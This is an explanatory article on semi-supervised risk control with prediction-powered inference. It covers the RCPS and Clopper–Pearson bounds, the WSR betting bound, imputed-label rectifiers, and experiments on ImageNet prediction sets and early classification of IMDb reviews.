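# Semi-supervised risk control via prediction-powered inference (Einbinder, Ringel and Romano)

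## Controlling a model's error rate with a small labelled sample

Semi-supervised risk control is a statistical method for tuning a machine-learning system so that its error rate stays below a limit the user has chosen, even when few labelled examples exist. Many systems have a setting that trades caution against usefulness. An image classifier, for example, can return a long list of possible diagnoses that nearly always includes the right one but gives the doctor little information. Shortening the list makes it more informative but more likely to omit the right diagnosis. To choose the setting, the user needs examples with known correct answers, which are often scarce because a person has to label each scan or document. With only a small sample, the user has to leave a wide safety margin, which makes the system more cautious than the chosen limit requires.

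Bat-Sheva Einbinder, Liran Ringel and Yaniv Romano, of the Technion in Haifa, proposed a way to narrow that margin. They posted their paper as a preprint in December 2024, revised it in July 2025 and published it in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in December 2025. Their method adds a large pool of unlabelled examples, uses a model to predict the missing labels, and corrects for the model's mistakes using the few true labels. The European Research Council funded the work through Romano's project SafetyBounds. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, SafetyBounds aims to put precise and interpretable error bounds on the predictions of "black-box" models, which are too complex for people to see why they answer as they do. The project plan lists scarce data as one of its problems, along with poor-quality data and data that drift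 after a system goes into use.

### The guarantee

In image classification, for example, the model gives each image X and candidate label y a score s(X, y), which is high when the label fits badly. The prediction set contains every label whose score is at most an adjustable threshold q, so raising q makes the sets larger. The loss L measures the error on one example, and here it is 1 if the true label Y falls outside the set and 0 otherwise. The risk R(q) is the expected loss on new examples at threshold q, which in this case is the share of images whose true label the set misses. Coverage is 1 − R(q).

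Other tasks call for other losses. In *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) give the example of brain scans, where the loss is 100 if the prediction set leaves out a stroke and 0.1 if it leaves out "normal". For photographs that show several objects, they use the fraction of the true labels that the set leaves out.

Nobody can observe R(q) directly. The user estimates it on a calibration set, n labelled examples that the model did not see in training, and picks a threshold q̂ on the strength of that estimate. The user also picks two numbers in advance, the highest acceptable risk α and a failure probability δ, and asks for

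P(R(q̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability here is over the random draw of the calibration set. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.1, at least 90% of the calibration sets that the user might have collected lead to a threshold with a true error rate of 15% or less. Bates and colleagues call prediction sets with this property risk-controlling prediction sets, or RCPS, and the name is now also used for their calibration procedure. They trace the idea to the "tolerance regions" of 1940s statistics, which contain a desired share of a population with high probability. The guarantee requires that the calibration examples and the future ones be independent draws from the same distribution. It holds even for a bad model, though the prediction sets will then be large and uninformative.

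Conformal prediction, the best-known technique for building prediction sets, has a different kind of guarantee that is easily confused with this one. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the technique from coverage to any bounded loss that shrinks as the sets grow. It picks the smallest threshold at which n/(n+1) times the average calibration loss, plus B/(n+1), is at most α, where B is the largest value the loss can take. The expected loss on the next example is then at most α. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this expectation is over the calibration data as well as the test point, so a threshold that is too low for one calibration set can be offset by one that is too high for another.

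In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut, using 1,000 calibration images and α = 0.1. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the risk averaged 0.0987 with a standard deviation of 0.0114, so many of the splits must have exceeded 10%, although part of the spread comes from the finite test set. A guarantee on the average risk suits someone who recalibrates every week and cares about the long run. A hospital that calibrates once and uses the result for years gets only one draw, so it is better served by the high-probability guarantee, which Einbinder, Ringel and Romano use throughout.

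### Step by step

RCPS runs as follows.

1. Before looking at the calibration data, the user fixes a grid of thresholds q₁, q₂, …, q_m and their order. For prediction sets the natural order starts with the largest q, the most cautious choice, and works down.
2. At q₁ the user computes an upper confidence bound on the risk, a number R̂⁺(q₁) that is at least as large as R(q₁) with probability 1 − δ or more.
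3. If the bound is below α, the threshold passes, and the user moves on to the next one.
4. At the first threshold whose bound is not below α, the user stops. The last threshold that passed is q̂.

If even q₁ fails, the procedure certifies nothing, and the user has to use something safe by construction, such as the set of all labels.

The bound in step 2 can come from any of several formulas. When the loss is always 0 or 1, the best choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which comes straight from the binomial distribution. Suppose that k of the n calibration examples are errors at some threshold. The bound is the largest error rate R for which k or fewer errors would still have a probability of at least δ:

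R̂⁺(q) = sup{R : P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ}.

The upper bound on the model's error rate is the highest rate at which seeing so few errors in the n labelled examples would not be too unlikely. Bates and colleagues recommend this bound for every binary loss. It involves no approximation, which matters most when n is small.

Each bound fails with probability up to δ, and the scan may check hundreds of them. We have not yet explained why the chance of failure doesn't accumulate.

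Bates and colleagues addressed this by assuming that the risk falls as q rises. If it falls continuously, there is a threshold q* at which the risk first reaches α, and every unsafe threshold lies below it. A scan down from the top can end on an unsafe threshold only if it passes q*, which requires the bound at q* to be below α even though the true risk there equals α. That bound fails with probability at most δ, so the scan ends on an unsafe threshold with probability at most δ, however wrong the other bounds are. Without the assumption, they wrote, a similar result would need control of the estimation error over all thresholds at once, which is a much more demanding requirement for a small sample.

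### Risks that rise and fall

Some risks can go up and down as the threshold moves. Examples are the share of false labels among those a model outputs and the accuracy lost by a model that stops reading a film review early, which is one of the cases Einbinder, Ringel and Romano test. By their Theorem 1, if the grid is fixed in advance and the bound is valid at each grid point separately, the q̂ from the four steps above satisfies P(R(q̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ whatever the shape of the risk.

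The proof treats each grid point as a test of the hypothesis that R(q_j) > α, and a threshold passes when the data reject that hypothesis. If every threshold is safe, no error is possible. Otherwise, let j₀ be the first position where the true risk exceeds α. Every threshold before j₀ is safe, so a scan that stops at or before j₀ returns a safe threshold. An error requires the threshold at j₀ to pass, which means that R̂⁺ is below α there while the true risk is above α. The bound fails in this way at j₀ with probability at most δ. Positions after j₀ do not matter, because the scan has already either stopped or made its error.

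The argument requires the user to fix the grid before seeing the calibration data. The position j₀ is unknown, but it does not depend on those data, so the guarantee for a single bound applies to it. If the user reordered the grid after seeing the data, j₀ would become random and this step would fail.

Einbinder, Ringel and Romano present the proof as a direct consequence of earlier work, and it is. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) recast risk control as the testing of many hypotheses. This procedure, which tests them in order and stops at the first failure, is called fixed-sequence testing. *Learn then Test* uses p-values where RCPS uses confidence bounds, but the two are interchangeable. For a binary loss, the Clopper–Pearson bound is below α exactly when the p-value, P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k), is below δ. The contribution of Theorem 1 is therefore modest. It shows that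 the RCPS scan, run on a grid fixed in advance, does not require a falling risk.

The average-case guarantee is harder to extend to non-monotone losses. Angelopoulos and colleagues show in *Conformal Risk Control* that for some of these losses their rule can produce an expected loss arbitrarily close to the maximum B, whatever α the user chose. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) explains this through a property called stability. When larger thresholds always mean smaller losses, the threshold chosen from n examples does at least as well on the test example as the one the user would have chosen with that example included, and the guarantee follows. When the loss can rise with the threshold, this comparison can fail. One repair is to replace the loss at each threshold with the largest loss at that threshold or any larger one. The new loss never rises with the threshold,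 but Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that the repair is only powerful when the original loss was nearly monotone. A second version, which *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares with the first, averages the losses before applying the same replacement. This gives a lower curve, but the rule compares it with α without correcting for the finite sample.

Theorem 1 holds for any order of the grid, but a poor order can make the result useless. If the risk curve is V-shaped and falls below α only in the middle of the range, a scan from either end starts at an unsafe threshold and usually stops there, leaving the user with no threshold. A single bump in the curve can also keep the scan from reaching a better region, since it stops at its first failure. In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest starting from several places along the grid, which requires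 dividing δ among the starting points. They also suggest using part of the labelled data to find a good order and running the test on the rest. Both approaches reduce the test's power, which is a bigger problem when labels are few.

Testing in a fixed order is still better than using the Bonferroni correction, the simplest correction for many tests, which divides δ by the number of grid points. With 130 labelled examples, α = 0.15, δ = 0.1 and 1,000 grid points, a threshold could pass with at most 5 errors under Bonferroni, compared with 13 under fixed-order testing.

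### What few labels cost

The rule allows at most 13 errors in 130, or 10%, although the user asked for 15%. A threshold with a true error rate of exactly 15% produces 19.5 errors in 130 on average, but it produces 13 or fewer in about 6.5% of samples, since P(Bin(130, 0.15) ≤ 13) ≈ 0.065. This is within the permitted 10% chance of failure. The probability of 14 or fewer errors is about 0.106, just over the limit. Equivalently, the Clopper–Pearson bound is about 14.2% for 13 errors, which passes, and about 15.1% for 14, which does not. The rule therefore targets roughly 90% coverage when the user asked for 85%. Some of this gap is due to rounding, because errors come in whole numbers and stopping at 13 leaves about a third of the permitted failure probability unused.

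The simple form of Hoeffding's inequality, which Bates and colleagues include for illustration, gives a much looser bound. It adds √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the observed error rate, whatever that rate is. At n = 130 this adds 9.4 percentage points, so a threshold could pass with at most 7 errors. Conformal prediction would accept 18, but its guarantee is weaker, because the true error rate would then exceed 15% for about 41% of calibration sets.

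The table gives the same calculation for other sample sizes, again with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.1. It assumes a fine grid and scores without ties. The last two columns describe the true coverage across repeated draws of the calibration set.

| Labelled examples | Most errors allowed | As a share | Average coverage | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0% | 93.8% | 5.9 points |
| 130 | 13 | 10.0% | 89.3% | 2.7 points |
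| 500 | 64 | 12.8% | 87.0% | 1.5 points |
| 1,000 | 135 | 13.5% | 86.4% | 1.1 points |
| 4,000 | 570 | 14.3% | 85.7% | 0.6 points |

At least 15 labelled examples are needed. With 14, even zero errors would not rule out an error rate of 15% at this level of confidence, so no threshold could pass. For a stricter limit of 1%, the minimum rises to 230.

The last column shows a second problem, which is that q̂ varies from sample to sample. With 130 examples, the scan lowers q̂ until one more step would produce a fourteenth error, so q̂ is the fourteenth-largest of the 130 scores that the model gave to the true labels. That score depends on a handful of unusually hard images, and another sample would contain different ones. With the same model and instructions, one user might get 87% coverage and another 92%. The second user's sets would be larger than necessary, and the user couldn't tell this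 from the calibration data.

Bates and colleagues call a labelled sample sufficient when the bound is within 10% of the true risk. In their simulations this took around 1,000 examples for a risk of 0.1, a few thousand for 0.01 and about 10,000 for 0.001. In a talk at the Technion, *Statistics-Powered Safe ML* (2025), Romano pointed to a 1941 paper by the statistician Samuel Wilks, who had asked how many samples a manufacturer needs for a stable prediction interval and had also arrived at about 1,000.

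Romano also wants guarantees that hold for particular groups of people, by age or ethnicity for example. Each group then needs its own calibration sample, so even a thousand labels, a small number in machine learning, can be hard to collect. A hospital with several thousand labelled scans can easily have only a hundred or so for the patients it is most worried about.

Both drawbacks come from the random variation in an error rate estimated from n examples. That variation shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes about four times as many labels. Einbinder, Ringel and Romano replace this estimate with a prediction-powered one, which also uses the unlabelled examples and can vary less for the same number of labels.

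## Using imputed labels to tighten the bound on the error rate

An unlabelled example can't be included in an ordinary count of errors, because without the true label we can't tell whether the prediction set missed it. A model can predict the missing label. This prediction is called an imputed label, and the loss computed with it is the imputed loss L̃. The obvious shortcut is to calibrate on the imputed labels and the n true ones together, as if they were equally accurate.

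This fails because imputed losses are often too low. The same model may supply both the imputed labels and the scores that decide which labels enter the prediction set. Its top prediction then has the lowest score, so the set leaves out the imputed label less often than the true one. Suppose that at some threshold the sets leave out 15% of the true labels but only 5% of the imputed ones. With 130 labelled and 24,870 unlabelled examples, 99.5% of the pooled losses are imputed, so the pooled average is about 5%. Adding more unlabelled data narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove this bias.

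### Correcting for the model's mistakes

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, addressed the same problem for scientists who have a few careful measurements and a great many machine predictions. In prediction-powered inference (PPI), the user averages over the predictions and then uses the measurements to estimate how far off that average is. Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, apply this to the risk. At each threshold q, the estimate is

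R̂_PP(q) = (1/N) Σ L̃_j(q) + (1/n) Σ [L_i(q) − L̃_i(q)].

The first sum runs over the N unlabelled examples. The second runs over the n labelled ones, and its average is the rectifier. To compute the rectifier, the user imputes labels for the labelled examples too and averages the change in loss when the true label replaces the imputed one.

The expected value of the estimate is E[L̃] + E[L] − E[L̃] = E[L], which is the true risk R(q). The two E[L̃] terms cancel because the labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same distribution. This doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, so the estimate is unbiased even if the model imputes labels at random.

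Accuracy does affect how much the estimate varies from sample to sample. The same formula can be written as the ordinary error rate on the labelled examples plus a correction, which is the mean imputed loss on the unlabelled examples minus the mean imputed loss on the labelled ones. If the 130 labelled images are unusually hard, the imputed loss will tend to be higher on them than on the unlabelled pool, so the correction will tend to lower the estimate. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, note that the correction is a control variate, a mean-zero quantity that cancels some of the noise in an estimate. Survey statisticians call the formula the difference estimator.

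The two averages in R̂_PP use separate examples, so their variances add:

Var(R̂_PP) = Var(L̃)/N + Var(L − L̃)/n.

With labels alone, the variance is Var(L)/n. Since Var(L − L̃) = Var(L) + Var(L̃) − 2Cov(L, L̃), the term Var(L)/n appears on both sides of the comparison and drops out. PPI has the lower variance when

Cov(L, L̃) > (1 + n/N) Var(L̃)/2.

If N is much larger than n and the two losses have equal variances, this means their correlation must exceed one half. A model can easily fall short of that. If the true and imputed losses are each 1 in 15% of cases but are unrelated, PPI doubles the variance, as discarding half the labels would. In the example with 15% true and 5% imputed errors, suppose every imputed error is also a true error. Then L − L̃ equals 1 in 10% of cases and its variance is 0.09, compared with 0.1275 for L. The user's 130 labels then give an estimate as stable as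 about 184 would without PPI. Putting a weight below 1 on the imputed losses would limit the harm from a bad model, but the user needs data to choose the weight.

### The general version

The calibration scan needs an upper confidence bound on the risk, and R̂_PP combines two samples of very different sizes. In the finite-sample algorithms of Angelopoulos and colleagues, the user computes one confidence interval for the mean prediction and another for the rectifier, then combines them. Either interval can fail, so they share the permitted failure probability δ. An appendix describes this splitting as "in fact not necessary", but the algorithms still use it.

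Einbinder and colleagues avoid the split by dividing the unlabelled examples among the labelled ones. Each labelled example gets a block of N/n unlabelled examples, and together they form one variable:

W_i = (average imputed loss in block i) + L_i − L̃_i.

With 24,870 unlabelled and 130 labelled examples, each block has 191 members and 40 examples are left over. The W_i are independent, each has expected value R(q), and their average is R̂_PP apart from the leftovers. The user can therefore use all of δ for a single bound on their mean. By Proposition 1, the scan with this bound keeps the RCPS guarantee, with the probability now taken over the draw of both the labelled and the unlabelled data. This follows directly from Theorem 1, since the bound is valid at each threshold.

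A rough calculation with the normal distribution shows how much the split would loosen the bound. In the example above, the margin between the estimate and the bound is 4.0 percentage points with labels alone and 3.4 points with a single PPI bound at δ = 0.1. With two bounds at 0.01 and 0.09, it is 3.8 points, so splitting loses about three quarters of the gain.

A drawback of the blocks is that W_i has a wider range than the original loss. For a 0/1 loss, the block average lies between 0 and 1 and L − L̃ lies between −1 and 1, so W_i can range from −1 to 2. The margin in Hoeffding's inequality is proportional to this range, so at n = 130 and δ = 0.1 the margin grows from 0.094 to 0.28. That is more than the permitted risk of 0.15, so a threshold could pass only if its estimated risk were below −0.13.

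### A bound based on betting

Hoeffding's inequality is so loose here because it allows for the largest variance that the range permits. That maximum is 2.25 for a variable between −1 and 2, whereas the variance of W_i in the example is about 0.09. The WSR bound, from *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020), adapts to the variance in the data, and Einbinder and colleagues recommend it for the general version.

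The WSR bound comes from a betting game. For a candidate value m of the true mean of the W_i, a gambler starts with a capital of 1 and, before seeing each W_i, bets that it will fall below m. Each bet multiplies the capital by 1 − ν_i(W_i − m), where ν_i is the size of the bet. If the true mean is m, the game is fair and the capital is a martingale, so no strategy can make it grow on average. By Ville's inequality, a nonnegative martingale that starts at 1 has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. With δ = 0.1, the gambler in a fair game has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching ten times the starting capital.

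If the capital grows tenfold at some m, that m is probably too high to be the true mean. The gambler plays the game for every candidate m at once, and the bound is the lowest m at which the capital passes 1/δ. The capital at a higher m is always at least as large, so the bound can be lower than the true mean only if the capital also passes 1/δ in the fair game, where m is the true mean. This happens with probability at most δ.

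The size of each bet is

ν_i = min{1/3, √(2 ln(1/δ) / (n σ̂²_{i−1}))},

where σ̂²_{i−1} estimates the variance from the earlier observations. When the W_i vary little, the gambler can bet more with less risk of a large loss. The capital then grows faster at candidates that are too high, which brings the bound down. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) illustrates the effect with 0/1 data. A variance-adaptive interval is much narrower for an event with a 99% chance than for one with a 50% chance, even though the number of observations is the same.

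The cap of 1/3 keeps the capital from going negative, since W_i − m can be as large as 3, but it is a serious restriction when there are few labels. At n = 130 and δ = 0.1, the square-root formula gives a bet above 1/3 whenever the variance is below about 0.32, so in the example the gambler bets 1/3 every time. Even if all the W_i were identical, 130 rounds would not be enough to multiply the capital by ten at a candidate 5 points above them, and the bound would be 5.4 points above the average. With a variance of 0.09, the cap no longer limits the bet once there are about 460 labelled examples.

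Einbinder and colleagues' other option is a bound from the central limit theorem, which is the average of the W_i plus z√(σ̂²/n), with z = 1.28 for δ = 0.1. The PPI package ppi_py also uses such normal approximations. The range of W_i doesn't enter the formula, so the margin is much smaller. But the bound has no finite-sample guarantee, because its failure probability is only sure to approach δ as n grows. The approximation is poor when errors are rare. A sample that happens to contain few errors gives a low average and a low variance estimate, so the margin is narrowest when the average most underestimates the error rate.

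### The binary version

The exact Clopper–Pearson bound applies only to counts of errors, so it can't be used on the W_i, which are not 0 or 1. Einbinder and colleagues therefore designed a second version for binary losses, which again bounds the two parts of the estimate separately.

The true loss L and the imputed loss L̃ are each 0 or 1. Their difference L − L̃ is 1 when the prediction set contains the imputed label but misses the true one, −1 when it contains the true label but misses the imputed one, and 0 when the two losses agree. The method clips this difference by replacing it with its positive part, (L − L̃)₊, which turns −1 into 0 and leaves the other values unchanged. The average of the clipped difference is the share of labelled examples whose prediction set misses the true label but contains the imputed one.

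The user computes a Clopper–Pearson bound on E[L̃] from the unlabelled examples, with failure probability δ₁, and another on E[(L − L̃)₊] from the labelled examples, with failure probability δ₂, where δ₁ + δ₂ = δ. The sum of the two is the bound on the risk. Lemma 1 proves that it is valid. Since clipping can only raise an average,

R(q) = E[L̃] + E[L − L̃] ≤ E[L̃] + E[(L − L̃)₊].

If both bounds hold, their sum is at least R(q). By the union bound, the probability that at least one fails is at most δ₁ + δ₂ = δ, even if the failures are dependent. Proposition 2 uses this sum as the upper bound on R(q) in the scan and gives the same guarantee as Proposition 1.

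Clipping makes the bound more conservative by exactly the probability that L = 0 and L̃ = 1, which is the probability that the set contains the true label but misses the imputed one. This cannot happen if the imputed label is always the one with the lowest score, because any set that contains the true label then also contains the imputed label. L is then never smaller than L̃, and clipping does not loosen the bound. Clipping does loosen it when a different model supplies the imputed labels. If the set contains the true label but misses the imputed one in 3% of cases, the target of the bound rises by 3 percentage points, and more data does not reduce this increase.

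Einbinder and colleagues also prove that clipping never increases the variance of the labelled term, but the gain is small. If hidden errors make up 10% of cases and the reverse disagreement 3%, the lower variance narrows a normal-approximation margin by only about 0.6 points at n = 130. The main benefit of clipping is that it makes the exact bound available.

### A worked comparison

We can calculate the user's gain from the formulas. Suppose n = 130, N = 24,870, α = 0.15 and δ = 0.1, and L ≥ L̃ always holds. For the binary version, let δ₁ = 0.01 and δ₂ = 0.09. With labels alone, a threshold can pass only if it makes at most 13 errors in 130, or 10%.

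Suppose the sets miss 5% of the imputed labels. With 24,870 examples, the bound on this rate is only about 5.3%, even at a failure probability of 0.01. That leaves about 9.7 points of the 15% limit for errors that the imputed labels hide. With 7 such errors among the 130 labelled examples, the second bound is about 9.1% and the threshold passes. With 8, the second bound is about 10.0% and the sum is just over 15%. The estimated total error can therefore be as high as 5% + 7/130, or about 10.4%, which is only slightly better than with labels alone. The unequal split of the failure probability helps, because with δ₁ = δ₂ = 0.05 the threshold would pass with at most 6 hidden errors.

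The table repeats the calculation for other imputed error rates and for the general version. Each cell gives the largest number of hidden errors at which a threshold still passes, followed by the estimated total error. The counts for the WSR bound hold for any order of the data, though some orders would allow more errors.

| Error rate on imputed labels | Binary version | General version, WSR | General version, central limit |
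|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13 (10.0%) | 10 (7.7%) | 14 (10.8%) |
| 5% | 7 (10.4%) | 5 (8.8%) | 9 (11.9%) |
| 10% | 2 (11.5%) | cannot pass | 3 (12.3%) |
| Highest possible, with perfect imputation | 0 (12.7%) | 0 (9.6%) | 0 (14.7%) |

The binary version gains more as the imputed labels reveal more of the errors. In the first row they reveal none, so the user is allowed 13 errors, the same as with labels alone. Even perfect imputation does not reach 15%, because finding no hidden errors in 130 labelled examples does not prove that there are none. The second bound is then 1 − 0.09^(1/130), or about 1.8%, and uncertainty about the imputed error rate takes up another half a percentage point.

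At this sample size, the general version with the WSR bound is stricter than using labels alone in every row, including the one with perfect imputation. The central-limit bound looks best partly because it breaks the guarantee. A threshold with a true risk of exactly 15% and an imputed error rate of 5% would pass in about 15% of samples, although the user asked for at most 10%.

### What the guarantee assumes

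Both propositions also require the unlabelled examples to be independent draws from the same distribution as the labelled ones. If a hospital has its own labelled scans but takes the unlabelled ones from another hospital, the two E[L̃] terms no longer cancel and the estimate is biased. The choice of which examples to label matters too. If doctors label the easy scans first, the rectifier will underestimate the model's mistakes on the rest, although the labels-only estimate will also be wrong.

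The imputing model must also be fixed before the user looks at the calibration data. It can be the same model that produces the prediction sets, as long as it was trained on separate data. A model trained on the labelled calibration examples may reproduce their labels almost perfectly, and the rectifier will then be close to zero even if the model makes many mistakes on the unlabelled pool. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping and demonstrate it on a dataset of house prices, where it produced confidence intervals that were too narrow and missed the true value too often. They consider both assumptions largely untestable, so the user has to justify them from how the data were collected and how the model was trained.

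## What the two experiments found

Einbinder and colleagues tested the method on photographs and film reviews. In both experiments, they calibrated with a small labelled sample and a large unlabelled one, then checked the result on thousands of other labelled examples.

### Prediction sets for photographs

The first experiment uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The ResNet-50 classifier, whose top prediction is right for about 81% of the images, supplies both the scores that build the prediction sets and the imputed labels. Einbinder and colleagues split 50,000 images evenly at random into test and calibration sets, and treated some of the calibration images as unlabelled. They aimed for 85% coverage (α = 0.15) with δ = 0.1, repeated the random split 100 times and compared five methods.

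| Method | Calibration data | Upper confidence bound | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Labelled | Clopper–Pearson | Any sample size |
| Binary version | Labelled and unlabelled | Two Clopper–Pearson bounds | Any sample size |
| General version, WSR | Labelled and unlabelled | WSR | Any sample size |
| General version, central limit | Labelled and unlabelled | Normal approximation | Only as n grows |
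| Naive pooling | Labelled and unlabelled | One bound on the pooled losses | None |

With few labels, the binary version did best among the methods whose guarantee holds at any sample size. It was less conservative than using labels alone, so its prediction sets were smaller. The general version with the WSR bound also met the limit but did worse than the binary version. With a few thousand labels, the WSR bound tended to beat both the binary version and labels alone. Einbinder and colleagues present these comparisons as plots, which show the direction of the differences but don't give exact figures for average coverage or set size.

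The binary version falls behind because it adds two margins, each computed with only part of δ. With 1,000 or more labels, Einbinder and colleagues gave each bound a failure probability of 0.05. In the earlier example, the sets miss 15% of the true labels and 5% of the imputed ones. With 4,000 labelled and 21,000 unlabelled images, the normal approximation gives margins of about 0.8 and 0.2 percentage points, or 1.0 together, compared with 0.7 for labels alone. The general version needs only one margin, and with this many labels the cap on the WSR bets no longer matters.

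The central-limit version was less conservative than the WSR version, but it broke the guarantee. With 130 labels, its coverage fell below 85% in 18% of the splits, where the user had allowed 10%. This is unlikely to be chance, since a true failure rate of 10% would produce 18 or more failures in 100 independent trials only about 1% of the time. The splits aren't fully independent because they reuse the same 50,000 images, but the result also fits the failure rate of about 15% calculated earlier for a similar case.

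### Where the imputed labels help

The gain on ImageNet depends on the score that builds the sets. Einbinder and colleagues used adaptive prediction sets (APS), a score from Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*. An older approach includes every label whose estimated probability passes a fixed cutoff, which often gives poor coverage on hard images. With APS, the user instead sorts the labels by probability and adds them up from the top. The score of a label y is the total probability of all labels ranked above it, plus a random part of its own probability:

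s(x, y) = Σ π̂_y′(x) over labels y′ with π̂_y′(x) > π̂_y(x), plus U · π̂_y(x),

where π̂_y(x) is the classifier's estimated probability for y and U is a random number between 0 and 1.

Romano and colleagues give an example with three labels whose probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose the user wants 50% coverage. A set that always contains the top label covers 60%. With APS, the top label's score is 0.6U, so at a threshold of 0.5 the set excludes it whenever U is above 5/6. This happens one time in six and lowers coverage to 50%. The set is empty in those cases because every other label has a score of at least 0.6.

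The same thing happens on ImageNet. The imputed label is ResNet-50's top label, so the imputed loss L̃ is 1 exactly when the prediction set is empty. The user can therefore use the unlabelled images only to estimate how often the randomisation produces an empty set, and still needs the labelled images to estimate how often a non-empty set misses the true label. PPI helps because some of the errors come from empty sets, which the user can count across 24,870 images instead of 130.

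This arrangement would therefore give no gain without the randomisation. If U were always 0, the top label would always be in the set and every imputed loss would be 0. The binary version would then be slightly worse than labels alone, because all the errors would be hidden and part of δ would go to a bound that adds no information. A hospital that doesn't want empty sets would need imputed labels from another source, such as a second model. Einbinder and colleagues call for better imputation strategies and score functions, because the method may not help when the imputed labels are inaccurate.

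The same formula explains how badly naive pooling fails. Einbinder and colleagues did set U to 0 for this method, which makes the sets larger and should have raised coverage, but they report that coverage was still too low. With 130 labelled images and every imputed loss equal to 0, the pooled error rate cannot exceed 130/25,000, or about 0.5%, even if the sets miss all 130 true labels. The scan therefore continues until each set contains only the top label. Coverage should then be about 81%, the classifier's accuracy.

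### Better imputed labels

In a second test on ImageNet, Einbinder and colleagues kept the labelled sample at 130 images and gradually replaced wrong imputed labels with the true ones. They still used ResNet-50 to build the prediction sets, and used the binary version throughout. As the imputed labels became more accurate, coverage varied less between splits, average coverage moved closer to 85%, and the sets became smaller.

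Coverage stayed somewhat above 85% even with accurate labels. Einbinder, Ringel and Romano attribute this to splitting δ between two bounds, but the split explains little of it. Giving each bound the full δ would remove only about 0.3 of the 2.3 percentage points calculated earlier for perfect imputation. The rest is mainly due to the small labelled sample.

The test also favours the method. Each imputed label is either ResNet-50's top label or the true one, so clipping does not loosen the bound, as in the main ImageNet comparison. Even a more accurate second model would get some images wrong that ResNet-50 gets right, and clipping could then loosen the bound.

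### Choosing how much to rely on imputed labels

Plain PPI gives the imputed losses full weight, however bad they are. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, introduced an adjustable weight λ. Applied to the risk, the estimate becomes

R̂_λ(q) = (1/n) Σ L_i(q) + λ [(1/N) Σ L̃_j(q) − (1/n) Σ L̃_i(q)].

With λ = 0 the user ignores the imputed labels, and λ = 1 gives plain PPI. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, because the expected value of the bracket is zero. The weight with the lowest variance is

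λ* = Cov(L, L̃) / [(1 + n/N) Var(L̃)].

The variance is a quadratic function of λ with its minimum at λ*, so it has the same value at 0 and 2λ*. Plain PPI therefore has lower variance than labels alone exactly when λ* is above 1/2. This condition is equivalent to the covariance condition in the previous section.

Angelopoulos and colleagues simulated the three possible cases by estimating the mean of a normal variable with variance 1, using predictions equal to the true value plus noise. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, λ* is about 0.99, and the tuned estimate behaved like plain PPI. When it is 2, λ* is about 0.2 and plain PPI has four times the variance of labels alone, and the tuned estimate behaved much like labels alone. When it is 1, λ* is about 0.5. Plain PPI is then no better than labels alone, but a weight of one half cuts the variance in half, and the tuned estimate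 clearly beat both.

In the main ImageNet comparison, the best weight λ* stays well above 1/2. The true loss L is never below the imputed loss L̃ there, so the formula for λ* reduces to (1 − R)/[(1 − R̃)(1 + n/N)], where R̃ is the expected imputed loss. With 130 labels and a risk of 15%, this is at least about 0.85, provided that some sets are empty. Full weight is therefore close to the best choice, and the comparison doesn't test the situation in which plain PPI does harm.

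The user has to estimate the weight λ* from data, which causes a problem for guarantees that hold at any sample size. The WSR bound needs the variables W_i to be independent draws with mean R(q). If the user computes the weight from the same labelled examples, each W_i depends on all the others, and the risk estimate is no longer exactly unbiased. This effect disappears as n grows, so a central-limit bound can reuse the data. Einbinder and colleagues found that a tuned central-limit bound was less conservative than both the untuned one and a bound from labels alone. The untuned bound already failed too often at 130 labels, so there is little reason to expect the tuned one to be safer.

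For the WSR bound, the user has to set some data aside to estimate λ*. Einbinder and colleagues tried this with 2,000 labelled and 23,000 unlabelled images, using 200 and 2,300 of them for the estimate and the rest for the bound. Tuning helped when the imputed labels were less accurate. When they were more accurate, it did slightly worse than plain PPI, because λ* was already close to 1 and the bound had fewer examples to work with. With only 130 labels, setting some aside would do much more harm, so the method uses λ = 1 by default. Later work, *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning*, uses a similar weight in training a model, where the benefit of the imputed labels also depends on their quality.

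### Stopping early on film reviews

In the second experiment, a language model classifies film reviews from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb) as positive or negative. Reading takes computing time, so the model should stop once it has read enough to classify the review. Each review is divided into timesteps, which are chunks of about the same number of tokens. After each chunk, the model gives an answer and a confidence. It stops at the first timestep t where its confidence reaches a threshold q_t, or at the end of the review. Calibration therefore has to set a vector of thresholds, one for each timestep.

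The method comes from *Early Time Classification with Accumulated Accuracy Gap Control* (Ringel, Cohen and colleagues, 2024). The loss is 1 if the model is wrong when it stops early but would have been right after the full text, and 0 otherwise. The expected loss is called the accuracy gap. It can rise or fall as the thresholds change, so the user needs a guarantee that doesn't assume a falling risk, such as Theorem 1.

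The average gap can stay within its limit even when the gap is large among the sequences that stop first. On Crop, one of their time-series datasets, Ringel and colleagues calibrated a single threshold to keep the average gap below 10%. The average was 8.6%, but among the 20% of sequences that stopped earliest the gap was 17.1%. They therefore require the gap to be at most α among all sequences that have stopped by timestep t, for every t at which any have stopped. Under this rule, the gap among the earliest 20% was 5.7%.

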